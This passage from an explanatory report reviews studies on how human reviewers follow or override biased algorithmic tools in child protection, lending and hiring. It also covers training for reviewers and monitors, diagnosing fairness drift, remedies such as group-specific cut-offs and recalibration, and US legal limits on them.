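Rittenhouse and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which Grimon and Mills gave child protection workers access to a risk score for some cases but not others. Access to the score reduced racial disparities in contact with child protection, especially among low-risk children, and fewer children went to hospital with injuries. However, only 4% of the children involved were Black.

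Allegheny County also offers rare evidence about a malfunctioning tool. From the tool's launch until December 2017, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some children. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite an earlier study that found workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores. Cheng and colleagues used corrected scores, so some of the disagreements they counted were with scores that the workers never saw. The workers' caution may have protected some families, but overriding individual scores didn't fix the fault, which lasted 16 months.

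### When disagreement helps and when it harms

Reviewers in all three cases had information that the tool lacked or had underused. Call screeners knew the allegation, loan evaluators had details that the AI had overlooked, and recruiters could search the whole database. By contrast, the professionals in the European Commission experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, whose choices disadvantaged women, were judging characteristics that the AI had already graded.

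Two studies of lending support the value of independent information, though they measure profit and accuracy, not fairness. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that loan officers added more to an AI's results when they gathered "soft" information, meaning impressions and facts that don't appear in standard records, and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's. *Second Opinions* examines LendingClub, a US lender that randomly selects some borrowers for human checks. The reviewers' changes to interest rates helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the AI's prediction.

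Reviewers may also be helped by forming an opinion before they see the tool's output, as caseworkers in Allegheny County did. This isn't enough by itself, since the chess players in Liu's reanalysis also chose a move first and then let bad advice change their minds. A caseworker's recommendation is better protected from bad advice because it goes into a report that someone else reads. Caseworkers also often discussed difficult cases with each other, which Cheng and colleagues think helped offset individual biases.

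Letting people overrule an algorithm can widen racial disparities. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of bail hearings in Kentucky, where judges saw a risk score but made their own decisions. Racial disparities were larger than they would have been if judges had followed the algorithm's recommendations, and larger than before judges had the algorithm.

Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega, in *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?*, studied small-business lending at a bank in Peru. Applicants took a psychometric test, and the bank automatically offered a loan to anyone who scored above a threshold. Loan officers could use their own judgement to assess the rest. Among applicants just below the threshold, women were less likely than men to take out a loan, so the officers' discretion didn't give women an equal outcome.

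The effect of discretion therefore depends partly on the direction of the reviewers' own bias. An employer could learn this from the applications that its recruiters judged without the tool for the baseline record.

Reviewers who follow a tool loosely could also reduce the effect of a bias that develops later, even if nobody notices the change. If the employer's reviewers followed its tool as loosely as the call screeners followed theirs, a six-point fall in the tool's selection rate for group B would lower the group's final rate by only about 1.5 points. But the employer would also lose about three-quarters of the benefit of any improvement in the tool.

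## What training changes in how overseers judge

Reviewers who often depart from a tool's recommendations protect applicants from its bias, but they also reject some of its good advice. Training would do more good if it taught them to disagree mainly when the tool is wrong. This requires making them better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, or changing how much evidence they want before they object. Some courses instead address reviewers' own prejudices, which can add to a tool's bias or partly cancel it.

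### How closely untrained people follow a biased tool

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington and Indiana University measured how strongly a biased AI influences people who have had no preparation. In their online experiment, 528 people in the United States screened résumés for up to four jobs each.

For each job, participants read about five male candidates and had four minutes to choose three to interview. Two candidates were White and two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). A separate panel had rated these four men's work histories about equally good, and their names and club memberships signalled their race. The fifth candidate clearly lacked the qualifications. Participants who didn't pick him had to take two people from one group and one from the other.

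Participants chose candidates for the first job without an AI. For the other three, a simulated AI recommended candidates evenly, with a moderate racial bias or with an extreme one. To set the moderate bias, the researchers measured how strongly three real language models favoured White men's résumés, then either copied that preference or reversed it. The extreme AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Some participants saw only well-paid jobs, such as nurse practitioner, and others only low-paid ones, such as housekeeper.

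The table shows how often the AI, and then the participants, favoured the White candidates.

| Type of AI | AI, well-paid jobs | People, well-paid jobs | AI, low-paid jobs | People, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias, as in real models | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias, reversed | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
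| Extreme bias that fits stereotypes | 100% | 90% | 0% | 14% |
| Extreme bias that contradicts stereotypes | 0% | 9% | 100% | 85% |

Without an AI, or with an unbiased one, people showed no significant racial preference. With a moderately biased AI, their choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. With an extremely biased AI, they favoured the same group as the AI about 90% of the time for well-paid jobs. If people choose two White candidates and one other in 90% of cases, each White candidate has a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others has a 55% chance, a ratio of 0.58.

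These results come from 1,526 scenarios. Wilson and colleagues discarded 345 others because the participant had chosen the unqualified candidate, and another 429 because the AI had recommended candidates at the wrong rates.

The design made it easy to follow the AI. The qualified candidates were about equally good, so people could accept the recommendations without choosing weaker candidates, and anyone who accepted both of the extreme AI's choices automatically favoured its preferred group. Each person also saw only three sets of recommendations, which gave them little chance to spot a pattern. These features may partly explain why they followed the AI so much more closely than the professionals in the European Commission's experiment did. The design also limits what training in assessing candidates could achieve, because a reviewer could defend every choice on merit.

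A low opinion of the AI protected people from some biases but not others. Among those who said its recommendations were not important to them, an extreme bias that fitted racial stereotypes changed choices by only 4% on average, while an equally extreme bias that contradicted stereotypes changed them by 49%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resisted the stereotypical bias because it was more obvious to them. The analysis was exploratory, but it is a reason to include examples other than familiar stereotypes when training reviewers, since a tool that drifts could become biased against any group.

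### Warnings that the AI makes mistakes

The simplest preparation is a one-sentence warning that the AI can be wrong, meant to encourage people to check more and accept less. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such warnings in three experiments. They reused the invented disease from their earlier work, with a simulated AI that was always wrong about one type of picture. Participants worked first with the AI and then without it.

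In the first experiment, the researchers told some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave the rest no figure. In the other two, they warned more generally that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The third experiment also included a group that read the warning but never had the AI's help.

The table gives the share of wrong answers on the type of picture that the AI always got wrong.

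| Experiment | What participants read | With the AI | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people online) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people online) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

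In the first experiment, students who read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than those who read no figure, but only in the second half of the phase with the AI. Those who read "80% correct", which describes the same AI, did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

The general warning had a clear effect in the second experiment, but hardly any in the third while the AI was on. People who had both the warning and the AI made about eight times as many errors as people who worked alone. After the AI was switched off, the unwarned group made significantly more errors than the group that had never used it, but the warned group no longer did. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning kept people from taking on the AI's bias. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other then either, so the third experiment only weakly supports this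 conclusion.

Knowing how often an AI errs is also not enough. The students who had read no figure estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either of the other groups' estimates, yet they followed its bad advice the most.

A warning could do harm if it also led people to reject good advice. In the first experiment, the warning made no difference on pictures where the AI was right, but people could judge most of those correctly without the AI. Recruiters assessing borderline applicants have more reason to rely on a tool, so a warning might harm their decisions more.

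### Practice on cases where the AI is wrong

Trainers can tell people that a tool can fail, or let them see it fail. In 2008, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared the two approaches in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. Students could also call up the gauges and check for themselves.

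The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail. During training, it missed two of the ten faults for half of the students, and the experimenter told them afterwards which faults they had caught. For the other half, it worked perfectly. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one.

| What happened in the test | Practice and warning | Warning only |
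|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 18% | 22% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis at the end | About 74% | About 74% |

Students who had practised also checked the gauges more often when no alarm was sounding, about 19 times a minute compared with 14. The groups were tiny (the 18% is two people out of 11), but the difference in the first row is statistically significant.

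The second row suggests that one real failure taught the other students as much as the practice had. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, likewise found that an aid's failures affect people more strongly than good experiences with it. A recruiter can't count on learning this way, because a broken oxygen valve is soon noticed, but a qualified applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects is usually not heard from again. Practice therefore has to use cases where the trainer already knows that the tool is wrong.

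The last row shows that practising with missed alarms did not make students any less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. In an earlier experiment described by Bahner and colleagues, people who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for missed alarms. People seem to learn which function of a system to distrust, so training has to cover each kind of failure that matters.

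When a hiring tool wrongly rejects someone, the error resembles a missed alarm, because nothing in the file prompts the reviewer to look closer. A wrong recommendation is more like a wrong diagnosis. A tool that drifts against group B mainly produces more wrong rejections, so a course that focuses on unsuitable candidates the tool recommended would prepare reviewers for the wrong problem.

Checking didn't always help, either. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every gauge they needed to prove it wrong. Trainers should therefore teach reviewers what the evidence in a file means, as well as telling them to open it.

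The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments on warnings and practice support this if "prevented" means removed altogether, but some of them did reduce people's errors, which could still be worth a few hours of a reviewer's time. Training can also be overdone. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early followed it less, and others in which such people became too reluctant to use it at all.

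### Teaching about the job, AI and statistics

Knowing the work better helps people recognise an AI's mistakes, but doesn't reliably stop the AI from influencing them. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about teaching. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors answered incorrectly 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. Without AI suggestions, the two groups did not differ significantly on the same questions.

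Lessons about AI are meant to give people realistic expectations of it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people did an exercise in which they played a language model in training, and 133 did not. Those who did the exercise rated their own AI literacy higher, at 55.2 points compared with 51.4. However, the study was about resisting persuasion, and these self-ratings don't show whether participants would catch a biased recommendation.

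System monitors need different training. They need to learn how much a monthly selection rate varies by chance, why a group's rate can fall while the tool stays the same, and why data on the borrowers a lender approved can't show how it treated the people it rejected. Without this knowledge, they could easily misread the figures. But nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether this training helps people notice a growing gap between groups.

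### Training about one's own prejudices

Half of the participants in the University of Washington experiment took an implicit association test before they screened résumés, and the other half took it afterwards. In this test, people sort words and pictures as fast as they can. Those who sort faster when White faces share a key with high-status words are scored as associating the two. Some employers use the test in courses on unconscious bias.

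People who took the test first were up to 13% more likely to select candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes. For well-paid jobs, preference for Black candidates rose by 13.0% and for Hispanic candidates by 12.7%. Preference for Asian candidates in low-paid jobs fell by 12.6%.

Wilson and colleagues suggest that employers could use such tests to make people more resistant to a biased AI. The result doesn't show that a training course would work, for several reasons:

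- Everyone took the same five-minute test, and only the order differed. Thinking about race and status moments before choosing may have influenced people briefly, without teaching them anything.
- The order changed the overall pattern of choices for well-paid and low-paid jobs (p = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The 13% is therefore a trend.
- The pattern combines choices made with and without an AI, and the researchers report no sign that the order changed how closely people followed it.
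- People's scores on the test did not predict their choices, so there is no evidence that learning about their own associations was what made the difference.

A shift towards candidates who don't fit stereotypes helps only when the tool favours those who do. If the tool already favours those who don't, the same shift widens the gap.

Chang, Milkman and colleagues (2019), in *The mixed effects of online diversity training*, tested a course that included an implicit association test. They randomly assigned 3,016 employees of a large global organisation to an hour of online training about bias or to a similar course on listening and making colleagues feel safe to speak up. The bias course explained how stereotypes affect decisions at work, gave employees feedback on their test results and let them practise ways of overcoming stereotypes.

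Right after the hour-long bias course, employees who had taken it expressed 0.15 standard deviations more support for women and were more willing to admit their own biases. The researchers then used real workplace programmes to observe behaviour without mentioning the course. They counted how many women each employee chose to mentor over coffee and nominated for an award, and checked whether employees were as willing to talk to a new female colleague as to a new male one. The course had no significant overall effect on any of these three measures.

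Some groups did change their behaviour. American women who had taken the course chose more women for the mentoring programme, although mostly to seek advice from senior colleagues. Employees in the United States also nominated more people from racial minorities for the award, but the increase came entirely from employees who belonged to minorities themselves. Chang and colleagues found that behaviour tended to change in groups that already supported women strongly, while attitudes changed most in groups that had supported them less. The people an employer most hopes to influence may therefore report different attitudes after such a course but behave much as they did before.

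Training affected hiring more when managers received it just before making a decision. *Behaviorally designed training leads to more diverse hiring* (Arslan, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at a telecommunications and engineering company, covering 10,433 vacancies and 3,385 hiring managers in the second half of 2022. Just before choosing whom to interview, some managers received an email with a link to a seven-minute video. In the video, two senior executives asked them to judge skills, think about which perspectives their team lacked and try to bring in someone from an underrepresented background. A second group received a video that made the case for effective teams without mentioning diversity, and a third group received nothing.

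| Effect of the diversity video, compared with no video | On being shortlisted | On being hired |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +3.0 points (12% more likely) | Not significant |
| Applicants from abroad | +2.7 points (13% more likely) | +2.1 points (20% more likely) |

These figures include managers who never watched the video, so they show the effect of sending it. The researchers planned the analysis of women in advance, but not the analysis of applicants from abroad. The video about effective teams had no significant effect compared with no video.

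The study didn't involve AI, and its result doesn't show that managers became better at noticing bias. Arslan and colleagues acknowledge that managers may have given more weight to diversity or simply complied with a request from their bosses. Either influence would continue whether or not a hiring tool was fair. The study is better evidence that the timing of a message matters than that its content does, although the researchers changed several features of ordinary training at once and can't say which one mattered.

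### Charts that show the AI's bias

Employers can also help people as they make a decision, so that they don't have to remember what a course taught them. A fairness explanation, for example, shows how differently an AI treats two groups. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 non-experts in the United States to decide whether to grant parole to people with criminal records. Half of the participants were Black and half were White, with equal numbers of men and women.

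Each person made eight decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendations, and 32 with recommendations and a chart. The chart showed the size and direction of the AI's supposed racial bias and how much each piece of information contributed to it. The researchers adapted real US court records so that the groups had identical criminal histories and reoffended at the same rate.

For each participant, the researchers calculated the gap in accuracy between decisions about Black and White candidates, regardless of which group's decisions were more accurate, and did the same for men and women. These gaps shrank from one condition to the next, as did several other measures of fairness. They conclude that the charts made decisions fairer.

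That conclusion is doubtful because a gap calculated from four decisions about each group will usually be large by chance alone, just as four coin tosses often give a lopsided result. The last row of the table gives the average gap that an unbiased person would show if they were right 60% of the time, which was roughly the accuracy in every condition.

| Average gap in accuracy, in points | Alone (8 decisions) | With the AI (16) | With the AI and chart (32) |
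|---|---|---|---|
| Between Black and White candidates | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Between men and women | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Expected from chance alone | 27 | 19 | 14 |

The measured gaps shrink about as much as they would if the chart had no effect. Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant distortion from the different numbers of decisions, but the calculation above suggests that the difference in numbers could account for the whole result. A fair comparison would need the same number of decisions in each condition.

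The charts also did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI (57% with the chart and 59% without it). However, participants had no real bias to correct, because the AI's recommendations were balanced between the groups and the researchers generated the charts from random numbers. The recommendations were also right only half the time. Participants scored the AI lower for ease of use with the charts (65 out of 100) than without them (73). Even after an introductory video, they correctly identified the amount of bias shown in the charts only 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. An employer that gives people a fairness chart should therefore check that they can read it.

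### How long the effects last

A tool may be fair for a year before it drifts, so the effects of training given at launch have to last at least that long, or the training has to be repeated. The experiments on warnings took about 15 minutes, and the spacecraft students were tested on the same day as their training. Chang and colleagues measured behaviour for longer, until 14 weeks after enrolment in the course had closed, but found little behavioural change to track. Arslan and colleagues sent their video just before managers made a decision, partly because earlier research they cite shows that the effects of attempts to reduce prejudice can fade quickly.

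Months of good recommendations could weaken the effect of training in another way. In these experiments, the AI failed within minutes or hours of the warning or practice. A reviewer who is warned in January that the tool can be biased, and sees nothing wrong until October, has reason to discount the warning. Repeating the warning every week may not help, since people tend to stop reading messages that never change. New practice cases are probably a better reminder because they require a decision, but nobody seems to have tested this over months.

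### A training plan for case reviewers

In the plan below, reviewers spend most of their time practicing and also receive warnings, which take little time. The evidence column refers to the training method, since none of the studies tested it on a tool that became biased after launch.

| What reviewers do | When | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Read how often the tool is wrong, and in which direction | Before launch, then with each batch of files | Some: warnings reduced errors in two of three experiments. Nobody tested repeating them. |
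| Judge practice files that include wrong rejections and wrong recommendations, with feedback | Before launch, then every three months | Some: one small experiment outside hiring. The three-month interval is a guess. |
| Read a short reminder of the selection criteria | Just before shortlisting | Indirect: a large field experiment supports the timing, but its message was about diversity. |
| Search a set of rejected files for qualified people | Before launch, then when a monitor asks for a search | None |
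| Take a one-off course on unconscious bias | Optional | Mostly negative: the course changed attitudes more than behaviour. |

In the running example, the tool wrongly rejects about 250 qualified people a month at launch and recommends about 50 unqualified ones. The warning could therefore read, "This tool makes mistakes on about 30 of every 100 applicants, and most of those mistakes are rejections of qualified people." Reviewers would then know to check rejections most closely, which they wouldn't learn from a general statement about AI.

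A practice set might contain 20 old applications that experienced recruiters have assessed without the tool. The tool might have rejected 14, five of them wrongly, and recommended six, two of them wrongly. At 15 minutes a file, the set takes five hours. Reviewers decide on each file, then find out what the recruiters concluded and why. The correct rejections matter as much as the wrong ones, because without them a reviewer could get a perfect score by objecting to everything. The trainer should record both missed errors and mistaken objections, and should vary which groups the wrongly rejected people belong to, so that reviewers don't learn to expect bias against only one group.

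Practice is meant to make reviewers better at recognising qualified people whom the tool has rejected. It won't enable an individual reviewer to notice a small fall in group B's selection rate. The skill is most useful when monitoring detects a fall and reviewers have to find out whether the tool is now rejecting qualified people, so the plan includes a rehearsal of that search.

### A training plan for system monitors

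There is less evidence about training monitors. The closest experiment is the one with the spacecraft simulator, where students also had to watch gauges and catch faults that an alarm had missed. It suggests that monitors should practise with charts that raise no alarm when something is wrong, as well as with charts that raise one.

| What monitors do | When | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how chance, pooled data and missing outcomes affect the figures | Before launch | None on whether it helps people notice fairness drift |
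| Answer questions about the organisation's own dashboard | Before launch and after every redesign | Indirect: many people misread a fairness chart after a video introduction. |
| Work through invented histories of a tool, including some in which the alarm fails | Before launch, then twice a year | Some: the spacecraft experiment, which had nothing to do with fairness |
| Explain a fall in one group's selection rate and say what data would settle the cause | With each history | None |
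| Rehearse suspending the tool or returning to an earlier version | Before launch, then once a year | None |

An invented history could consist of 12 months of applications and recommendations for each group. In some histories nothing changes, and the monitor has to avoid flagging ordinary variation. In others, group B's recommendation rate drops to 24% in month 5, and the monitor has to notice the drop and estimate when it began. At least one history should contain gaps that cancel out, as in the earlier example of warehouse and finance jobs. A computer can generate as many histories as needed, so a monitor can practise on 20 in an afternoon and see several years' worth of problems.

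The trainer should also include a history in which the number of qualified applicants really has fallen. A monitor who has only practised on faulty tools may blame the tool every time. The right answer in this exercise is to ask for a review of rejected applications before ordering any change.

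## Finding the cause and correcting the system

An alarm means that a gap has probably opened, but it doesn't reveal the cause. Group B's selection rate could fall from 30% to 24% because of a broken data field, a retrained model or a change in who applies, and the right remedy for one of these can make another worse. An employer can work in this order:

1. Check the data feed and the monitoring figures themselves.
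2. Limit the harm while the investigation continues.
3. Find out whether the applicants, the inputs, the outcomes, the model or the reviewers have changed.
4. Choose a remedy that fits the cause, and try it on saved applications before using it on new ones.

### Checking the data and limiting the harm

Data faults are the first thing to check because the check is quick and their effects can look like those of almost any other cause. In Allegheny County, a technical fault gave some children wrong risk scores for 16 months. In hiring, a job site might redesign its form and start sending the hiring tool a blank for "years of experience." If group B's applicants use that site more than group A's do, group B's selection rate falls.

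The monitor can look for such a fault by comparing the share of blank fields in each group with the baseline. The monitor can also run a quick test by sending 50 applications saved from launch through the whole system, since an unchanged model should give each one the same score as before. The monitor should also check that nobody has changed how applicants are sorted into groups.

If the data are sound, finding the cause may take weeks, and in the running example 12 people lose a place every month. Interim measures should be easy to reverse and apply to everyone. For example, the employer could delay sending out rejections or ask reviewers to read the highest-scoring tenth of rejected applications. Reading these 71 files a month would take about 18 hours at 15 minutes a file.

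### Which pattern points to which cause

| What the monitor finds | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Saved applications get new scores, though nobody changed the model | A fault in the software or the data feed |
| The overall selection rate moves, but each group's own rate doesn't | A change in the size of the groups |
| The retrained model selects 24% of group B, but the original would select 30% | The retraining |
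| The original model would also select 24% | A change in the applicants' recorded details |
| The tool's recommendations stay the same, but the final decisions change | The reviewers |
| Selection rates stay the same, but people with the same score do better or worse than before | A change in what the details indicate |

The row on group sizes follows from a formula that Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, use to connect fairness with changes in the population:

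overall rate = group A's rate + group B's share of applicants × (group B's rate − group A's rate)

If a tool accepts 30% of applicants from group A and 24% from group B, its overall acceptance rate is 28.8% when group B makes up 20% of applicants and 27.6% when it makes up 40%. Someone watching only the overall rate might think the tool had become stricter, although its rate for each group hasn't changed.

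A lender can separate further causes with two checks from the official commentary on US lending rules, as amended by the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). In the first, the lender compares recent applicants with those it used to validate its scoring system. In the second, it counts how many borrowers in each score band fall behind on payments. The commentary recommends these checks for keeping a system accurate and doesn't mention comparing groups, but a lender that runs both on group B alone can distinguish three kinds of change.

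| What changed in group B | Spread of scores | Repayment within each score band |
|---|---|---|
| Only the applicants' details | Changes | Stays about the same |
| Only what the details indicate | Stays the same | Changes |
| The share who would repay, with the details of good and bad payers unchanged | Changes | Rises or falls in every band |

A fall in the share who would repay can also be recognised, because it lowers repayment in every band. If that share drops from 50% to 35%, as in the earlier credit example, the odds of repayment in each band are multiplied by 0.54. Repayment falls from 90% to 83% in a strong band, from 80% to 68% in a middle one and from 60% to 45% in a weak one. If only one band got worse, the lender should look for a different cause. The check covers only bands in which the lender approves people, and the lender has to wait for the loans to run before using it.

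Lenders often use the population stability index to measure how much applicants have changed. For each category, such as short or long credit histories, the index multiplies the change in the category's share of applicants by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, and adds up the results. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* treats a value above 0.25 as a meaningful change.

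Suppose the share of group B's applicants with short credit histories rises from 25% to 50%, while group A's stays at 25%. The index is 0.27 for group B alone, but only 0.01 for all applicants together, of whom group B makes up a fifth. A lender that calculated the index across all applicants, as is usual, would miss a change large enough to create a ten-point equal-opportunity gap in the earlier example.

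### Reading the rejected files

Suppose the employer finds no fault in the data, and the original model would also select 24% of group B. The applicants' details have changed, but the employer doesn't know whether group B has 100 qualified applicants a month or only 80. To find out, someone has to read rejected applications, and the result is easy to misinterpret.

| | Group A | Group B, if 100 are qualified | Group B, if 80 are qualified |
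|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 560 | 152 | 152 |
| Rejected although qualified | 200 | 60 | 40 |
| Share of the rejected who are qualified | 36% | 39% | 26% |
| Share of the qualified who are selected | 50% | 40% | 50% |

The tool has become unfair in the case where 36% of group A's rejected applicants and 39% of group B's were qualified, though a reader who found these similar percentages might conclude that it treats the groups alike. The monitor has to work out the last row from the readers' findings and the number of selected people who were qualified.

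If readers judged every file correctly, they would need to read about 75 of group B's rejected files, which would take about 19 hours, to tell whether the rejections included 60 qualified people or 40. This assumes a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. If they recognised only 60% of the qualified people and wrongly counted 10% of the others as qualified, they would need about 270 files, or nearly two months of rejections. The monitor would also need to know those error rates, and could get them from the reviewers' practice files.

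### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it costs | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override single cases | Mistakes that a reader can recognise | Reviewers' time, every month | The monitor's view of the tool, if the log keeps only final decisions |
| Return to an earlier version | A gap that retraining caused | Whatever the newer version did better | Results for applicants unlike those the old version learned from |
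| Recalibrate by group | Predictions that are too high or too low for one group | Enough known outcomes in each group | Equal selection rates, if one group's predictions fall |
| Use a separate cut-off for each group | A gap in whichever measure the organisation chooses | Often some accuracy | Other fairness measures, and possibly the law |
| Retrain on recent data | A change in what the details indicate | Months of waiting for outcomes | Fairness, if the new data reflect the system's own decisions |
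| Accept some rejected applicants at random | Nothing directly, but it supplies missing outcomes | Extra interviews, or loans that default | The finances of borrowers who can't repay |

If retraining caused the gap, the simplest remedy is to return to an earlier version. But the gap will probably come back if the employer retrains on the same data, so someone has to find out what was wrong with the data before retraining again.

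### Why overrides treat the symptom

To restore group B's rate through overrides, reviewers must find 12 more people each month among the 152 the tool rejects. Reading all 152 files takes 38 hours. Suppose the reviewers object to 60% of the wrong rejections and 10% of the correct ones, then pick 12 people at random from those whose rejections they objected to.

If 60 of the 152 are qualified, about ten of the 12 will be qualified, and the employer will have selected half of the qualified applicants in group B, as it does in group A. If only 40 are qualified, about eight of the 12 will be, and the employer will have selected 60% of the qualified applicants in group B, compared with 50% in group A. Group B's overall selection rate returns to 30% in both cases, so an employer that only aimed to select 60 people from group B wouldn't know whether it had removed a gap between the two groups' qualified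 applicants or created one.

Even when overrides help, they don't change the tool. It rejects similar people the next month, and the reviewers have to find another 12. If the gap widens, 12 is no longer enough, and if the reviewers get busy, the correction stops. Overrides are therefore most useful as a temporary measure while the employer looks for the cause.

Mamman, Basri and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiasing on the Fly*, propose a way to select cases for human review. For each applicant, their system creates copies that differ only in protected traits such as sex or ethnic origin. If the model would decide differently about any copy, the system sends the case to a reviewer with an explanation, and the reviewer accepts or overrides the decision. They didn't test this design on reviewers. It would also flag no cases if the model didn't use protected traits as inputs, because every copy would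 get the same score. Such a model could drift against group B in hiring by relying on applicants' colleges or career gaps, and the system would flag none of its decisions.

### Separate cut-offs for each group

An organisation can also change the score that applicants need. Lowering the cut-off for everyone selects more people from group B, but it may not narrow the gap between the two groups' selection rates. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a cut-off low enough to select 30% of group B would select about 37% of group A. The employer would have 65 more people to interview each month, 53 of them from group A, and the gap would grow slightly.

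Setting a separate cut-off for each group can close the gap directly. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, published in September 2026, tested how well this works in eight evaluations covering criminal justice, income, law school, consumer credit, farm lending, healthcare, education and a set of benchmark data. Two of the eight used the same law school records. The researcher trained up to three types of model on each dataset, then used a standard tool to set each group's cut-off so that the groups would get a given prediction equally often. The table counts each combination of model and dataset.

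| Gap before the correction | Combinations | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Between 5 and 20 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Less than 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The study concludes that separate cut-offs tend to help where the gap is large and can do harm where it is small. The five failures among the large gaps had two avoidable causes. Four came from tiny groups, such as the single Native American defendant in one test set. When the researcher left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the gap narrowed in all four. In the fifth case, the researcher had chosen the cut-offs using the same records that trained the model, which had practically memorised them. Those cut-offs widened the gap from 24 to 36 points, but cut-offs chosen on separate records reduced it to less than one point.

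The evidence of harm is more limited. The three small gaps that widened grew by 0.1 to 2.2 points, and they were between income bands or types of business, not protected groups. The running example's six-point gap falls in the middle range, where the study has only three results, all from one healthcare survey. All three gaps narrowed when the cut-offs came from separate records.

Closing a gap can also make everyone worse off. In the consumer credit data, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the correction, the ratio was almost exactly 1, but the share predicted to default had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every income band. That was twice the true default rate. Part of the rise came from the tool's method of balancing errors, and the study didn't separate this effect from that of the fairness correction. A monitor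 should look at each group's rate as well as the gap.

The loss of accuracy varied too. On the law school data, three models lost 1, 15 and 16 percentage points of accuracy for almost the same reduction in the gap. Nine of the 21 corrected models still had gaps above ten points, so an organisation has to measure the result of a correction before relying on it. The study corrected gaps in fixed datasets, not gaps that had developed in use.

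### Recalibration in a simulated recession

Strictly speaking, recalibration adjusts predicted probabilities until they match actual outcomes. In the earlier credit example, recalibrating would have given the lender a reason to approve fewer people from group B.

*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) uses "recalibration" more loosely, to mean adjusting groups' cut-offs or the weight of certain inputs. It simulated lending from 2015 to 2024, including a recession in 2020 and 2021 in which unemployment rose from about 5% to over 15%. The researcher trained each model on all the years up to a given point, then tested it on the next year. The gap in selection rates between racial groups varied from about one to three percentage points and was largest around the recession. Recalibrating by group reduced the average gap by 2.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 3.5).

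That reduction is about as large as the racial gap at its worst. Since the study also compared people by sex, age, region, income and employment, the average may include larger gaps than the racial one, but the paper doesn't make this clear. The models also identified very few of the borrowers who later defaulted, so it's hard to judge how the correction would work in a more useful model.

The paper reports that recalibration did not reduce performance, but it measured performance by AUC, which could hardly have shown a loss. AUC is the chance that a model gives a random defaulter a higher risk score than a random person who repays. Moving a cut-off changes who gets a loan without changing anyone's score, so AUC stays the same however many decisions get worse. To tell whether decisions got worse, a lender would need to compare the numbers of defaults and wrongly rejected applicants before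 and after the change.

### The legal limits on treating groups differently

Using separate cut-offs closes a gap by treating people with the same score differently because of their group. This is often illegal in the United States. Since 1991, Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, has forbidden employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A hiring tool that scores applicants probably counts as such a test.

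More indirect corrections are in dispute. In the leading case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it had no "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would be liable if it kept the results. The Office of Legal Counsel went further in a June 2026 opinion, arguing that even a change that is neutral on its face is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that reading, an employer could be liable for retraining a tool just to raise group B's selection rate.

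Former EEOC leaders reject this reading, arguing that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined and ignores how the majority resolved the conflict, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. The *Ricci* majority also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. That suggests correcting the tool for future applicants rather than rearranging existing results.

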